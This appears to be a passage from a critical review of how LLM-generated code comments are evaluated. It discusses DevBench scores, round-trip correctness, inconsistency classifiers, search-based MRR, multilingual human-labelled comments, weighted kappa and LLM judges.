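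The scoring formula raises other doubts. It multiplies the result by 1.2 when sections average between 100 and 200 words and by 0.7 when they average fewer than 50, so it builds in a preference about length. It also treats a high rating for hallucination (invented content) as bad, but Ghrab and colleagues describe the highest rating on that criterion, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 3.52, as a low rate of invention. Either the formula penalised the models that invented least, or the judges found the most invention in the best-ranked documentation. Ghrab and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that no human experts checked the ratings, and the agreement they report among the four judges could come from preferences the models share.

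Robinson and Kummerfeld recommend using an LLM judge together with an embedding metric during development and having people do the final evaluation. The embedding metric avoids the risk that a judge favors its own company's models. But its score still depends on the reference comment, so when the two scores disagree, somebody has to read the comment to find out which is right.

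## Can a comment be tested the way code is?

The simplest way to test comments is to add them to a benchmark that already scores code by running it. DevBench, the code-completion benchmark by Kumarappan and colleagues, does this in its category for translation between code and natural language, which has 300 of the 1,800 items. In some items the model must write code from a description, and in others it must write a docstring, a Javadoc comment or similar text for existing code.

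### Three scores that disagree

Each completion gets a Pass@1 score, which depends on hidden assertions, lines of test code that stop the program with an error if a stated condition is false. Two other scores, first-line exact match and a cosine similarity calculated from tokens, measure similarity to the reference. If the cosine vectors count tokens, as the description suggests, the true comment A ("Returns the number of active users.") and the false comment C ("Return the number of inactive users.") would both score 0.83 against the developer's docstring. The true but reworded B ("Count the users who are currently active.") would score 0.46.

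The third score comes from an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It rates how relevant a completion is to the surrounding code and how helpful it is, each from 0 to 5, and the two ratings add up to a score out of 10. These are the results for six of the nine models that Kumarappan and colleagues tested, with the natural-language category shown separately:

| Model | Pass@1, all items | Pass@1, natural language | Token similarity, natural language | First-line match, natural language | Judge, all items |
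|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5% | 31.5% | 0.51 | 48.0% | 6.11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.3% | 29.3% | 0.56 | 53.0% | 7.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.5% | 31.5% | 0.47 | 40.7% | 6.07 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.8% | 22.5% | 0.56 | 45.7% | 9.13 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 32.1% | 21.3% | 0.42 | 35.0% | 9.22 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 27.1% | 25.3% | 0.48 | 48.0% | 6.07 |

Each of the top five models had its lowest Pass@1 in the natural-language category. The same pattern appeared in an earlier, easier version of the benchmark, where Claude 4 Sonnet scored 78.9% in this category and GPT-4o scored 58.2%.

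The scores ranked the models differently. GPT-5.5 led on Pass@1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on similarity, while the judge scored Mistral Medium 3.5 highest even though it was well behind on tests. The judge gave GPT-5.5 and the much weaker GPT-5.4 Nano nearly the same score. A completion can look useful and still fail its tests. In their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Kumarappan and colleagues describe a tension between helpfulness and correctness that matters for developers' trust.

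Some of the judge's results are hard to explain that way. Mistral's C# completions passed no tests, never matched a first line and had a similarity of 0.00 to the references. Any two pieces of C# code share at least a few brackets and keywords, so the outputs were probably empty or damaged. The judge gave them 9.26 out of 10. Either the judge read different text from what the other metrics scored, or its ratings depended very little on the completion. It also gave DeepSeek's C++ completions 9.70 and its JavaScript completions 5.42, although the model's Pass@1 was about 45% in both languages.

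The judge did better in a direct comparison with people. On 450 completions, its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with the average of three annotators' scores. The judge and that average differed by more than two points in 50 cases. In 19 of those, the judge gave high marks to plausible code with a subtle error, such as a loop that stops one step too early. In 13 others, all from the natural-language category, it marked down short, accurate comments because they lacked optional parts such as a `@param` entry. Such a judge would tend to score a long comment with a small mistake above a short, accurate one.

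### What the assertions can check

For each item, Kumarappan and colleagues join the code before the gap, the model's completion, the code after the gap and the assertions into one program and run it. This works well when the gap calls for code. One Java item describes a class that must create only one instance of itself, even when several parts of a program try to get one at once. The model writes the method, and the assertions check that two calls return the same object.

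When a model has to fill a gap in code with a comment, the wording doesn't affect how the program runs, so an ordinary assertion can catch only a comment that breaks the program, such as one missing its closing delimiter. An assertion can check a Python docstring, but only by looking for particular words.

Suppose a test requires the docstring of the function that counts active users to contain "number of active users". A passes and C, which is false, fails, but B also fails even though it is true. Shortening the phrase to "active users" doesn't help. B still fails because its words are in a different order, and C now passes because "inactive users" contains "active users". Such assertions are still string matching, with a short list of required phrases instead of the whole reference.

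Python item 15 in the earlier version of DevBench had a further flaw. Its assertions looked for exact phrases in a docstring that was already in the prompt, so nothing tested the text that the model wrote. A completion that merely copied the code after the gap could pass. A simplified item with the same flaw might look like this:

```python
def count_active(users):
    """Return the number of active users."""
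    # (the model writes a comment here)
    return sum(1 for user in users if user.active)

assert "number of active users" in count_active.__doc__
```

The assertion is true before the model writes anything, so "Skip the active users" would pass, as would an empty line. If the model repeated the `return` statement, the test would still pass, because Python would run the first copy and never reach the second. A high Pass@1 on such an item shows only that the model didn't break the program.

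Careful instructions can't easily prevent this. Kumarappan and colleagues reproduce one of the prompts they gave to the language models that wrote the items, which covers C++ items about library functions. It excludes any item with "multiple equally valid completions". That rule is sensible for code, but nearly every function has several valid docstrings. The results would also be easier to interpret if the two directions of translation were reported separately, since the 31.5% for GPT-5.5 combines items where tests check the model's code with items where tests can hardly check its text.

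First-line exact match has the opposite weakness, since it can overrate documentation. In Javadoc and similar formats, the first line is often just the opening delimiter, `/**`, as in one C++ reference from the earlier version. A model can match that line by starting a comment, without describing anything. Averaged over the nine models, the natural-language category had the highest first-line match of the six categories (45.0%) and the lowest Pass@1 (25.3%). The delimiters may explain part of the difference. The first line of a method's code can also be easy to predict from a detailed description, so some of the matches may be legitimate. Skipping lines that contain only a delimiter would show how much of the difference the delimiters explain.

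The prompt may have lowered the models' scores. It was the same for all items and specified code only, without explanations or comments. This keeps chatty introductions out of code completions, but for some items in this category the right answer is a comment. The size of the effect is unclear, though Kumarappan and colleagues report that the prompt's format significantly affected results in their early trials.

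### Rebuilding the code from the comment

A comment can be tested indirectly, by writing code from it and running that code. In this round-trip test, one model describes a function, a second model writes a new function from the description alone, and the original function's tests check whether the new one works. For the function that counts active users, comments A and B should both lead to code that passes, while C should lead to code that counts the wrong accounts and fails. The test would classify all three comments correctly, which none of the string-matching metrics did.

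The result depends on the test inputs. If the only test had two accounts, one active and one inactive, the code from C would also return 1 and the false comment would pass. The original function supplies the right answer for any input, so a researcher can run both versions on hundreds of generated inputs without writing an expected result for each.

Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) included a test of this kind, HumanEvalExplain, in *OctoPack*, a study of code models that follow instructions. It uses the 164 problems that Chen and colleagues wrote for Codex, translated into five more programming languages. The steps are:

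1. The model receives a correct solution without its docstring and writes an explanation, which may be no longer than the original docstring.
2. Software deletes any stretch of 20 or more characters that the explanation shares with the solution.
3. The same model receives the explanation in place of the original problem and writes the function again.
4. The benchmark's tests run on the new function.

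GPT-4 passed about 65% of the Python problems when it worked from its own explanations of the code, compared with about 87% when it worked from the original docstrings. The explanations evidently left out or misstated something important in a fair number of cases.

Steps 1 and 2 exist because a model could otherwise explain a function by copying it. They don't stop a model from translating the code into English line by line:

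"Start a count at zero, go through the users one at a time, add one whenever a user's active field is true, and return the count."

Almost any code model could rebuild the function from that sentence, which shares no long stretch of characters with the code. But the sentence would tell a programmer reading the code nothing new, and one who wanted to call the function would prefer "Return the number of active users". The round-trip test favors detailed comments, whether or not readers need the detail.

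A length limit helps, but how much depends on where the limit comes from. A limit equal to the length of the developer's docstring, 34 characters, would exclude the line-by-line version, which has 128, but it would also exclude B, which has 41 and is a good comment. The developer's comment would then affect the score again, through its length if not its wording. Many of the docstrings by Chen and colleagues are also long because they include sample inputs and outputs, so a limit based on them would leave room for a line-by-line account of a short function.

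A model that sees the function name in `count_active(users)` may also write the right code without reading the comment. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, deal with this by repeating the second half of the test with an uninformative description. They subtract that result from the result with the real description and call the difference the lift. They wanted to evaluate models on code that nobody had described, so the method needs no reference comment.

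Suppose a model rebuilds the function in 7 out of 10 attempts from its name alone, in 8 with comment B and in 1 with comment C. The lift is 0.1 for B and −0.6 for C. If the function were named `process`, the name wouldn't reveal its purpose, and the lift for B might be 0.8, though the comment would be no more accurate. Lift measures how much a comment adds to what the rest of the code already shows, which is reasonable to want from a comment but isn't the same as correctness. Ten attempts are also too few to tell a lift of 0.1 from chance.

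A round trip can fail because the comment is bad or because the model that reads it is a poor programmer. If a model describes 90% of functions adequately and writes correct code from 90% of adequate descriptions, it will pass about 81% of the time, and the score doesn't show which step failed. Giving every comment to the same strong coding model would make different comment writers comparable and prevent a weak model from misreading its own comments. But a strong model can hide a comment's faults. Many of the usual test problems have been public for years, so it may recognise one from a vague or slightly wrong description and write the solution from memory.

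The standard is nearly as strict as the one Chen and colleagues used when they graded docstrings by hand, because a comment can fail if it omits any behaviour that a test checks. It suits API documentation better than one-line summaries, because people who use a library without reading its code need to know the special cases.

The test misses the value of some comments that explain why code is written a certain way. A model could rebuild the line below "Zero here for compatibility with older clients" without knowing the reason, so the lift would be close to zero, even though this may be the only comment in the file that a maintainer needs. Bugs cause a different problem. If the code is wrong and the comment describes what the developer intended, the rebuilt function will work correctly and therefore differ from the original.

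### Looking for contradictions

*Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders* describes two tests that don't need runnable code or a reference. The first uses a classifier trained to decide whether a comment and a function are inconsistent. Its training data was 40,688 pairs of Java methods and Javadoc comments, taken from developers' edits in projects with public histories.

Suppose a function counts all users and has the comment "Return the number of users." A developer changes it to count only active users and updates the comment. Pairing the old comment with the new code gives an example of inconsistency, as does pairing the new comment with the old code. If the developer changes the code but leaves the comment alone, the comment counts as consistent with both versions.

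These examples are harder than the mostly unrelated comments that SIDE learned to reject. The wrong comment was written for an earlier or later version of the same method and may differ from the right one by only a word, so a classifier trained on them has at least some chance of detecting "inactive".

The labels are guesses about what developers were thinking, though. A developer who speeds up a function and corrects the comment's grammar in the same edit creates two false examples of inconsistency. A developer who changes the function's behaviour but forgets to update the comment creates a false example of consistency, from the kind of outdated comment the classifier is meant to find.

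On held-out pairs with labels of this kind, the classifier was right 87% of the time. It caught 81% of the inconsistent comments, and 92% of the comments it flagged were labeled inconsistent. Those figures imply that it also flagged about 6% of the consistent ones. The researchers then ran it on 4,985 Java methods, each with the developer's comment and comments from three small neural networks and six large language models. It flagged 15% of the developers' comments, but if its error rates were the same there, the true share of inconsistent ones would be closer to 12%.

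The classifier flagged between 0.5% (GPT-4 Turbo) and 4.0% of each language model's comments, which is less often than it flags consistent comments by developers. Even a perfect set of comments should have scored around 6% if the classifier treated it like its training data, so the language models' comments must differ from developers' in some way that makes the classifier less likely to flag them, perhaps because they follow the code more literally. The low figures are still a good sign, but they aren't error rates, and GPT-4 Turbo's 0.5% doesn't show that only one in 200 of its comments was wrong.

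A model could also get an excellent score on this test by writing only vague comments, since "Processes the users" contradicts nothing. A project could still use the classifier to flag comments for someone to check, because a vague comment does less harm than a false one.

### Using the comment as a search query

The second test uses the comment as a search query. A search model receives the comment and 1,000 methods, including the one the comment describes, and ranks the methods by how well they fit the comment. The comment scores 1 if its own method comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/10 if tenth, and so on. The average over all comments is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR).

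GPT-4 Turbo's comments had a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.968, compared with 0.817 for the developers' comments. A comment scores at most 1/2 if its own method isn't ranked first, so the correct method must have ranked first for at least 94% of GPT-4 Turbo's comments and at least 63% of the developers'.

A vague comment scores badly on the search test, because "Processes the users" fits many methods. The search test therefore makes up for the main weakness of the contradiction test, but it does little to catch a false comment that is on the right topic. The other 999 methods come from the same test set, which draws on thousands of projects, so hardly any of them will count users by account status. A search for "Return the number of inactive users" would probably rank the function that counts active users first, and the false comment would get full marks. It would lose marks only if the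 collection also contained a function that counts inactive users.

Restating the code works even better in this test than in the round trip. A comment that repeats the names in the code, such as "sum over users if user active", makes an excellent query but explains the code poorly. Developers often leave those names out because the reader can already see them.

### Agreement with readers

To check the two tests, the researchers had students with more than three years' programming experience rate ten comments on each of 357 methods, without showing them who had written which. Two students rated each comment from 1 to 5 for naturalness, consistency with the code and usefulness. The last column is the average of the three:

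| Source of the comments | Average words | BLEU | Flagged as inconsistent | Search score (MRR) | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCS | 8.7 | 21.55 | 31.84% | 0.561 | 3.29 |
| DOME | 8.9 | 22.20 | 24.99% | 0.630 | 3.32 |
| SIT | 8.7 | 22.54 | 23.65% | 0.640 | 3.36 |
| Developers | 11.8 | – | 15.05% | 0.817 | 3.48 |
| StarCoder2 | 13.8 | 14.59 | 3.95% | 0.875 | 3.58 |
| text-davinci-003 | 13.5 | 17.49 | 3.65% | 0.883 | 3.69 |
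| Code Llama | 14.2 | 14.73 | 2.91% | 0.901 | 3.72 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 15.6 | 12.39 | 2.31% | 0.921 | 3.85 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.2 | 12.91 | 1.30% | 0.956 | 3.96 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16.4 | 11.24 | 0.52% | 0.968 | 4.03 |

Both tests ranked all ten sources in the same order as the readers did. BLEU can't score the developers' comments because they are the references, but among the other nine sources it ranked 30 of the 36 pairs in the opposite order from the readers. Readers rated GPT-4 Turbo's comments best, but those comments had the lowest BLEU score.

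That is an impressive result for the two tests, but it is less convincing because ranking the sources by comment length alone puts 41 of the 45 pairs in the readers' order. Although length does not measure accuracy, the better models in this sample wrote longer comments, so almost any measure that rises with model quality, or with the number of informative words, will rank the sources much as the readers did. A longer comment is also usually a better search query.

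The agreement is also between averages for whole sources, so the study doesn't show whether readers gave low ratings to the particular comments that the classifier flagged. A developer would need to know that before relying on a warning. Comparing the same ratings with the classifier's flags comment by comment could answer the question. This comparison would be especially useful within the output of a single model, where differences between sources can't produce the agreement.

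### Comments as training data

The study also tested how useful comments are as training data. It used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write new comments for about 2.07 million functions in the CodeSearchNet dataset, at a cost of about $2,000. It then trained one copy of CodeT5, a small code model, on the original dataset and another on the version with the new comments.

Both copies then had the same further training in code summarisation, with developers' comments as the examples. The copy that had started with GPT-3.5's comments wrote summaries with an average MRR of 0.905, compared with 0.823 for the other. On an embedding metric the two were almost level, at 0.600 and 0.594. The researchers used GPT-3.5's comments as the references for that metric, which favoured the copy that had already learned from such comments. MRR, the search score, also has a bias, towards comments that stay close to the code,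 as GPT-3.5's seem to.

The retrained model did better at generating code and at translating it between programming languages. These gains are better evidence, because the output in those tasks is code, so a preference for one style of comment can't raise the score directly. They suggest that GPT-3.5's comments described the functions more reliably than the developers' did, at least for a model learning to connect words with code. But the result covers two million comments at once and doesn't show which ones are false.

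## Can any automatic score tell a correct comment from a wrong one?

A developer reading a generated comment needs to know whether that particular comment is correct. Katzy and colleagues tested overlap metrics, embedding metrics and LLM judges on the same set of comments, each labelled by people. They published the labels and a first round of tests in *A Qualitative Investigation into LLM-Generated Multilingual Code Comments and Automatic Evaluation Metrics* (Katzy, Huang and colleagues, 2025), then tested newer embedding models and the LLM judges in 2026.

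### 12,500 labelled comments

The team searched GitHub for files containing common words in Chinese, Dutch, English, Greek or Polish. They removed licence notices, TODO notes, contact details and automatically generated comments, and kept 500 files per language. Five open code models with seven to eight billion parameters each (CodeGemma, CodeLlama, CodeQwen1.5, GraniteCode and StarCoder2) then filled in a missing comment in each file, given the surrounding code and the first three tokens of the developer's comment.

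Six researchers, including at least one with native-level command of each language, compared the results with the originals. Developing the error categories and labelling the comments took 500 hours. To count as correct, a comment had to contain everything in the original. These are the totals for the five models together:

| Language | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,599 (64%) | 689 (28%) | 212 (8%) |
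| Dutch | 1,170 (47%) | 489 (20%) | 841 (34%) |
| Polish | 978 (39%) | 772 (31%) | 750 (30%) |
| Greek | 705 (28%) | 662 (26%) | 1,133 (45%) |
| Chinese | 289 (12%) | 1,015 (41%) | 1,196 (48%) |

CodeGemma did best in English, where 406 of its 500 comments were correct, 76 partly correct and 18 incorrect. In Chinese, only 55 were correct. A score that measures quality should therefore be much lower for the Chinese comments than for the English ones.

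The researchers also sorted the errors into 26 types. Of roughly 15,000 errors, about 8,300 concerned the comment's meaning, 5,000 were model habits such as repetition, and 1,700 were language mistakes such as a wrong gender ending. The other 84 broke the format of a comment. Greek comments had about fifteen times as many language mistakes as English ones.

The most common error, with almost 3,400 cases, was invented content that the surrounding code made plausible. These errors are hard for any score to detect, because the comment has the right topic and often the right vocabulary. The model also made cruder errors, writing past the point where the comment should have ended in about 2,300 cases and adding code that was meant to run in about 2,800.

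### Real comments and random words

In one test, Katzy and colleagues replaced the generated comments with nonsense. They made "uniform noise" by drawing random tokens from a model's vocabulary until the text was as long as the developer's comment. For "targeted noise", they drew the tokens from the surrounding file, so the nonsense contained words related to the topic.

BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR scored most noise close to 0, although METEOR gave some of it high scores. For BERTScore and CodeBERTScore (a version built on a model trained on code), the scores for noise and for real comments overlapped heavily. BARTScore, which uses the probability a language model assigns to a text, did somewhat better, but its scores also overlapped.

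The function that counts active users shows how this can happen. Six words picked from its code might read "users if sum active for user". The table compares this noise with the true comment B ("Count the users who are currently active.") and the false comment C ("Return the number of inactive users."). The BERTScore column uses the same invented word similarities as before, with 1 for identical words and 0.5 for most others:

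| Text | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 (unsmoothed) | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.17 | 0 | 0.67 |
| B, true | 0.31 | 0 | 0.76 |
| C, false | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.95 |

BERTScore ranks the noise just below B, because "users" and "active" match perfectly in any order. The two overlap metrics score the noise low, but they score B almost as low. BLEU-4 doesn't distinguish B from random words.

Overlap metrics reliably detect nonsense because it shares few word sequences with the reference, but a correct paraphrase may share just as few. When Katzy and colleagues plotted the scores of the real comments by label, most overlap scores were low, with a tail of high ones, while the embedding scores were mostly near the top. Correct comments tended to score slightly higher under both kinds of metric, but no threshold separated them cleanly from the partly correct and incorrect ones.

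Two of the co-authors had seen the same problem in their bachelor's theses. Panchu (2024), in *LLM of Babel*, labelled the accuracy of 600 Dutch comments written by CodeQwen1.5. Fully accurate comments had higher ROUGE-L and single-word BLEU scores on average, but partly accurate ones scored about the same as inaccurate ones. Some accurate comments looked nothing like the original, and some wrong ones closely resembled it. Ziemlewski (2024), in *LLM of Babel*, judged about a quarter of Code Llama's Polish comments correct, although most BLEU scores were close to 0.

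### Scores across languages

Overlap metrics compared languages better than embedding metrics did, and their averages fell roughly in line with the experts' labels. The embedding metrics scored Chinese only slightly below English, although experts had labelled 5.5 times as many English comments correct. CodeBERTScore and BARTScore even ranked Greek first, although experts rated only Chinese lower.

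Some of the overlap metrics' success may be unrelated to quality. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so software that splits text at spaces would treat most of a sentence as one word and give almost any rewording a score of 0. Polish has seven grammatical cases, and a noun with a different ending counts as a different word. Both effects would lower the scores in languages where the models also happened to do badly.

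The embedding scores were also hard to compare across languages, because BERTScore used one underlying model for English, another for Chinese and a third for the other three languages. A score of 0.8 from one model may not mean the same as 0.8 from another. Scores may still be useful within a single language, which may also be why a third thesis titled *LLM of Babel*, on Greek comments by StarCoder2, called semantic similarity a reliable measure.

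### Turning a score into a verdict

Katzy and colleagues converted the scores into labels to avoid relying on their absolute values. For each embedding metric, they estimated how the scores of correct, partly correct and incorrect comments were distributed, and set thresholds where the distributions crossed. They then labeled each comment according to the range its score fell in. This favored the metrics, because the team set the thresholds using the same comments it tested them on.

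They tried 73 underlying models, including multilingual, single-language and code-trained ones, and none of these groups was consistently better. They also gave the models the whole file as context, which should help detect invented details. With this context, BERTScore agreed better with the experts for some models and worse for others, with no change on average, while BARTScore became clearly worse. Some models separated noise from real comments almost perfectly, and others did no better than guessing.

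A high score was still informative in English. Experts had judged only 1.4% of the English comments that BERTScore's thresholds labelled correct to be incorrect, compared with 23.3% in Greek. Much of that difference arises because 8% of all the English comments were incorrect, compared with 45% of the Greek ones. A comment labelled correct was about a sixth as likely to be incorrect as the average comment in English, and about half as likely in Greek.

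### What weighted kappa measures

To compare these labels with the experts', the team used quadratically weighted kappa. Simple percentage agreement would be misleading, because a judge that called every English comment correct would agree with the experts 64% of the time without reading anything. Kappa compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement to expect if the judge gave out the same number of each label at random:

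```
weighted kappa = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement
```

The judge that always answers "correct" scores 0, the value for chance agreement. Quadratic weights make large disagreements count for more, with a penalty of 1 for confusing "correct" with "partly correct" and 4 for confusing "correct" with "incorrect".

Suppose an expert and a judge label the same 100 comments:

| Expert's label | Judge: correct | Judge: partly correct | Judge: incorrect |
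|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (60) | 45 | 5 | 10 |
| Partly correct (30) | 3 | 7 | 20 |
| Incorrect (10) | 0 | 1 | 9 |

They differ by one step on 29 comments and by two steps on 10, so the observed disagreement is (29 + 4 × 10) / 100 = 0.69. Random labels in the same proportions would give 1.48. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.69/1.48, or 0.53.

That number hides a large difference between the judge's "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. The expert agrees with 45 of the 48 "correct" verdicts but only 9 of the 39 "incorrect" ones.

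*Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa* (Warrens, 2012) describes another weakness of quadratic weights. If there are three categories and one rater uses the first and last equally often, kappa doesn't depend on how often the raters agree on the middle one. In one example, the number of agreements on the middle category rises from 0 to 21 to 71 while the other cells stay the same. Overall agreement rises from 45% to 84%, but kappa stays at 0.50.

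The condition nearly holds for the Polish comments, of which experts called 978 correct and 750 incorrect. A judge's kappa on these comments would hardly show whether the judge recognised partly correct ones. Warrens recommends linear weights, which count a two-step disagreement twice as much as a one-step disagreement, whereas quadratic weights count it four times as much.

### The judges

Eight language models served as judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and two sizes of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model. Each judge received the code, the original comment, all five generated comments for that file and the list of error types. The judge had to name the errors in each comment and label the comment correct, partly correct or incorrect. The instructions were in the same language as the comments.

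The team tried four prompts. The plain one told the judge to ignore the length and order of the comments. Another had it reason in seven steps before answering, a third gave it a checklist for each error type, and the last split the work into seven requests, each about a few related errors.

The best combinations of judge and prompt reached a kappa of 0.6 to 0.8, except in Chinese, where all of them stayed just below 0.3. Under three of the four prompts, the judges agreed with the experts better than the embedding metrics did. Splitting the judgment into seven questions worked much worse, because a wrong answer to any of them could lower the final label. Step-by-step reasoning helped a little, but the choice of model mattered more.

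Katzy and colleagues call 0.6 to 0.8 moderate agreement, citing a 2012 paper on kappa in medical research in which McHugh calls any value below 0.60 inadequate. That scale was meant for ordinary kappa, which gives no partial credit for near misses. Quadratic weights give partial credit and often produce much higher values. For one small table in Warrens's paper, ordinary kappa is 0.21 and quadratic kappa is 0.58. The judges therefore probably agree less than "moderate" suggests.

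The mistakes followed a pattern like the one in the invented table. The judges' most common mistake was calling partly correct comments incorrect. Experts usually agreed when a judge called a comment correct, but they often accepted comments a judge had rejected. In English, the judges were stricter than the experts overall. In the other languages, a favourable verdict was more likely to be wrong than in English.

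The judges' kappas were also lower in English than in Dutch, Polish or Greek, which surprised the researchers. One likely reason is that the experts' English labels vary less, since most are "correct". Kappa divides by expected disagreement, which is smaller when labels vary less, so a few harsh verdicts lower it a lot. The Chinese labels also vary little, but that alone wouldn't explain why the Chinese results were so much worse.

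Judges reliably noticed runnable code, web addresses and personal information, which are visible on the surface, but they agreed only weakly with experts about invented details that fitted the code. They also often reported missing detail where the experts had not. For many error types, almost none of the judges' reports matched the experts' labels. Some of the unmatched reports may still have been right, since a judge would be marked wrong for reporting an error that the expert had overlooked.

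Some judges also failed to answer. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-VL, a large open model from Alibaba, returned empty answers to more than 80% of the Dutch requests and 60% of the Polish ones. This did not happen with other prompts. A team that adds a language or rewrites its prompt would have to test its judge again.

### How far the results carry

The code models are small base models from 2023 and 2024, trained to continue text rather than to follow instructions. That explains many of their crude errors, such as continuing past the comment into code. Current models make fewer of these errors, so their wrong comments are more likely to be fluent and on topic. The scores would probably be worse at detecting such comments, as CodeRPE was on the fluent but partly false ones in *ReFEree*'s benchmark.

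The definition of "correct" favours metrics that use the reference. A true comment about a different aspect of the code than the reference describes gets both a poor label and a low overlap score, so the two agree even if a reader would find the comment good.

Supplying the first three tokens favours overlap metrics too. If the model had to continue from "Return the number", it couldn't write B. It might write "Return the number of users who are active", which scores 0.71 on ROUGE-L if the supplied words count, compared with 0.31 for B. Even if the software leaves those words out, they push the model towards the developer's sentence structure and away from paraphrases like B. Overlap metrics could not separate the labels even with these advantages.

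Any memorised comments would also have made the overlap metrics look better at telling correct comments from wrong ones. The files came from public repositories, and most of the models' makers don't disclose their training data. A model that had seen a file in training could reproduce the developer's comment, which would get a perfect overlap score and be labelled correct.

Unreliable labels would instead make every score look worse. Katzy and colleagues acknowledge that only a few people labelled each language, and they don't report how often two experts agreed. The concern is greatest for Chinese, where every kind of automatic score agreed poorly with the labels, including scores from judge models made by Chinese companies. The comments may have been unusually hard to assess, or the person labelling them may have applied the rules differently from the other labellers.

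Panchu's thesis suggests how much the labeling rules matter. Like part of the later study, it evaluated CodeQwen1.5's Dutch comments, but it counted a comment as partly accurate if it had some accurate content and needed correction before use. The thesis rated 48% of the comments partly accurate and 30% inaccurate, while the later study rated 22% partly correct and 47% incorrect. The samples differed, and the thesis covered only Java, but a score threshold tuned to one set of labels would probably not suit the other.
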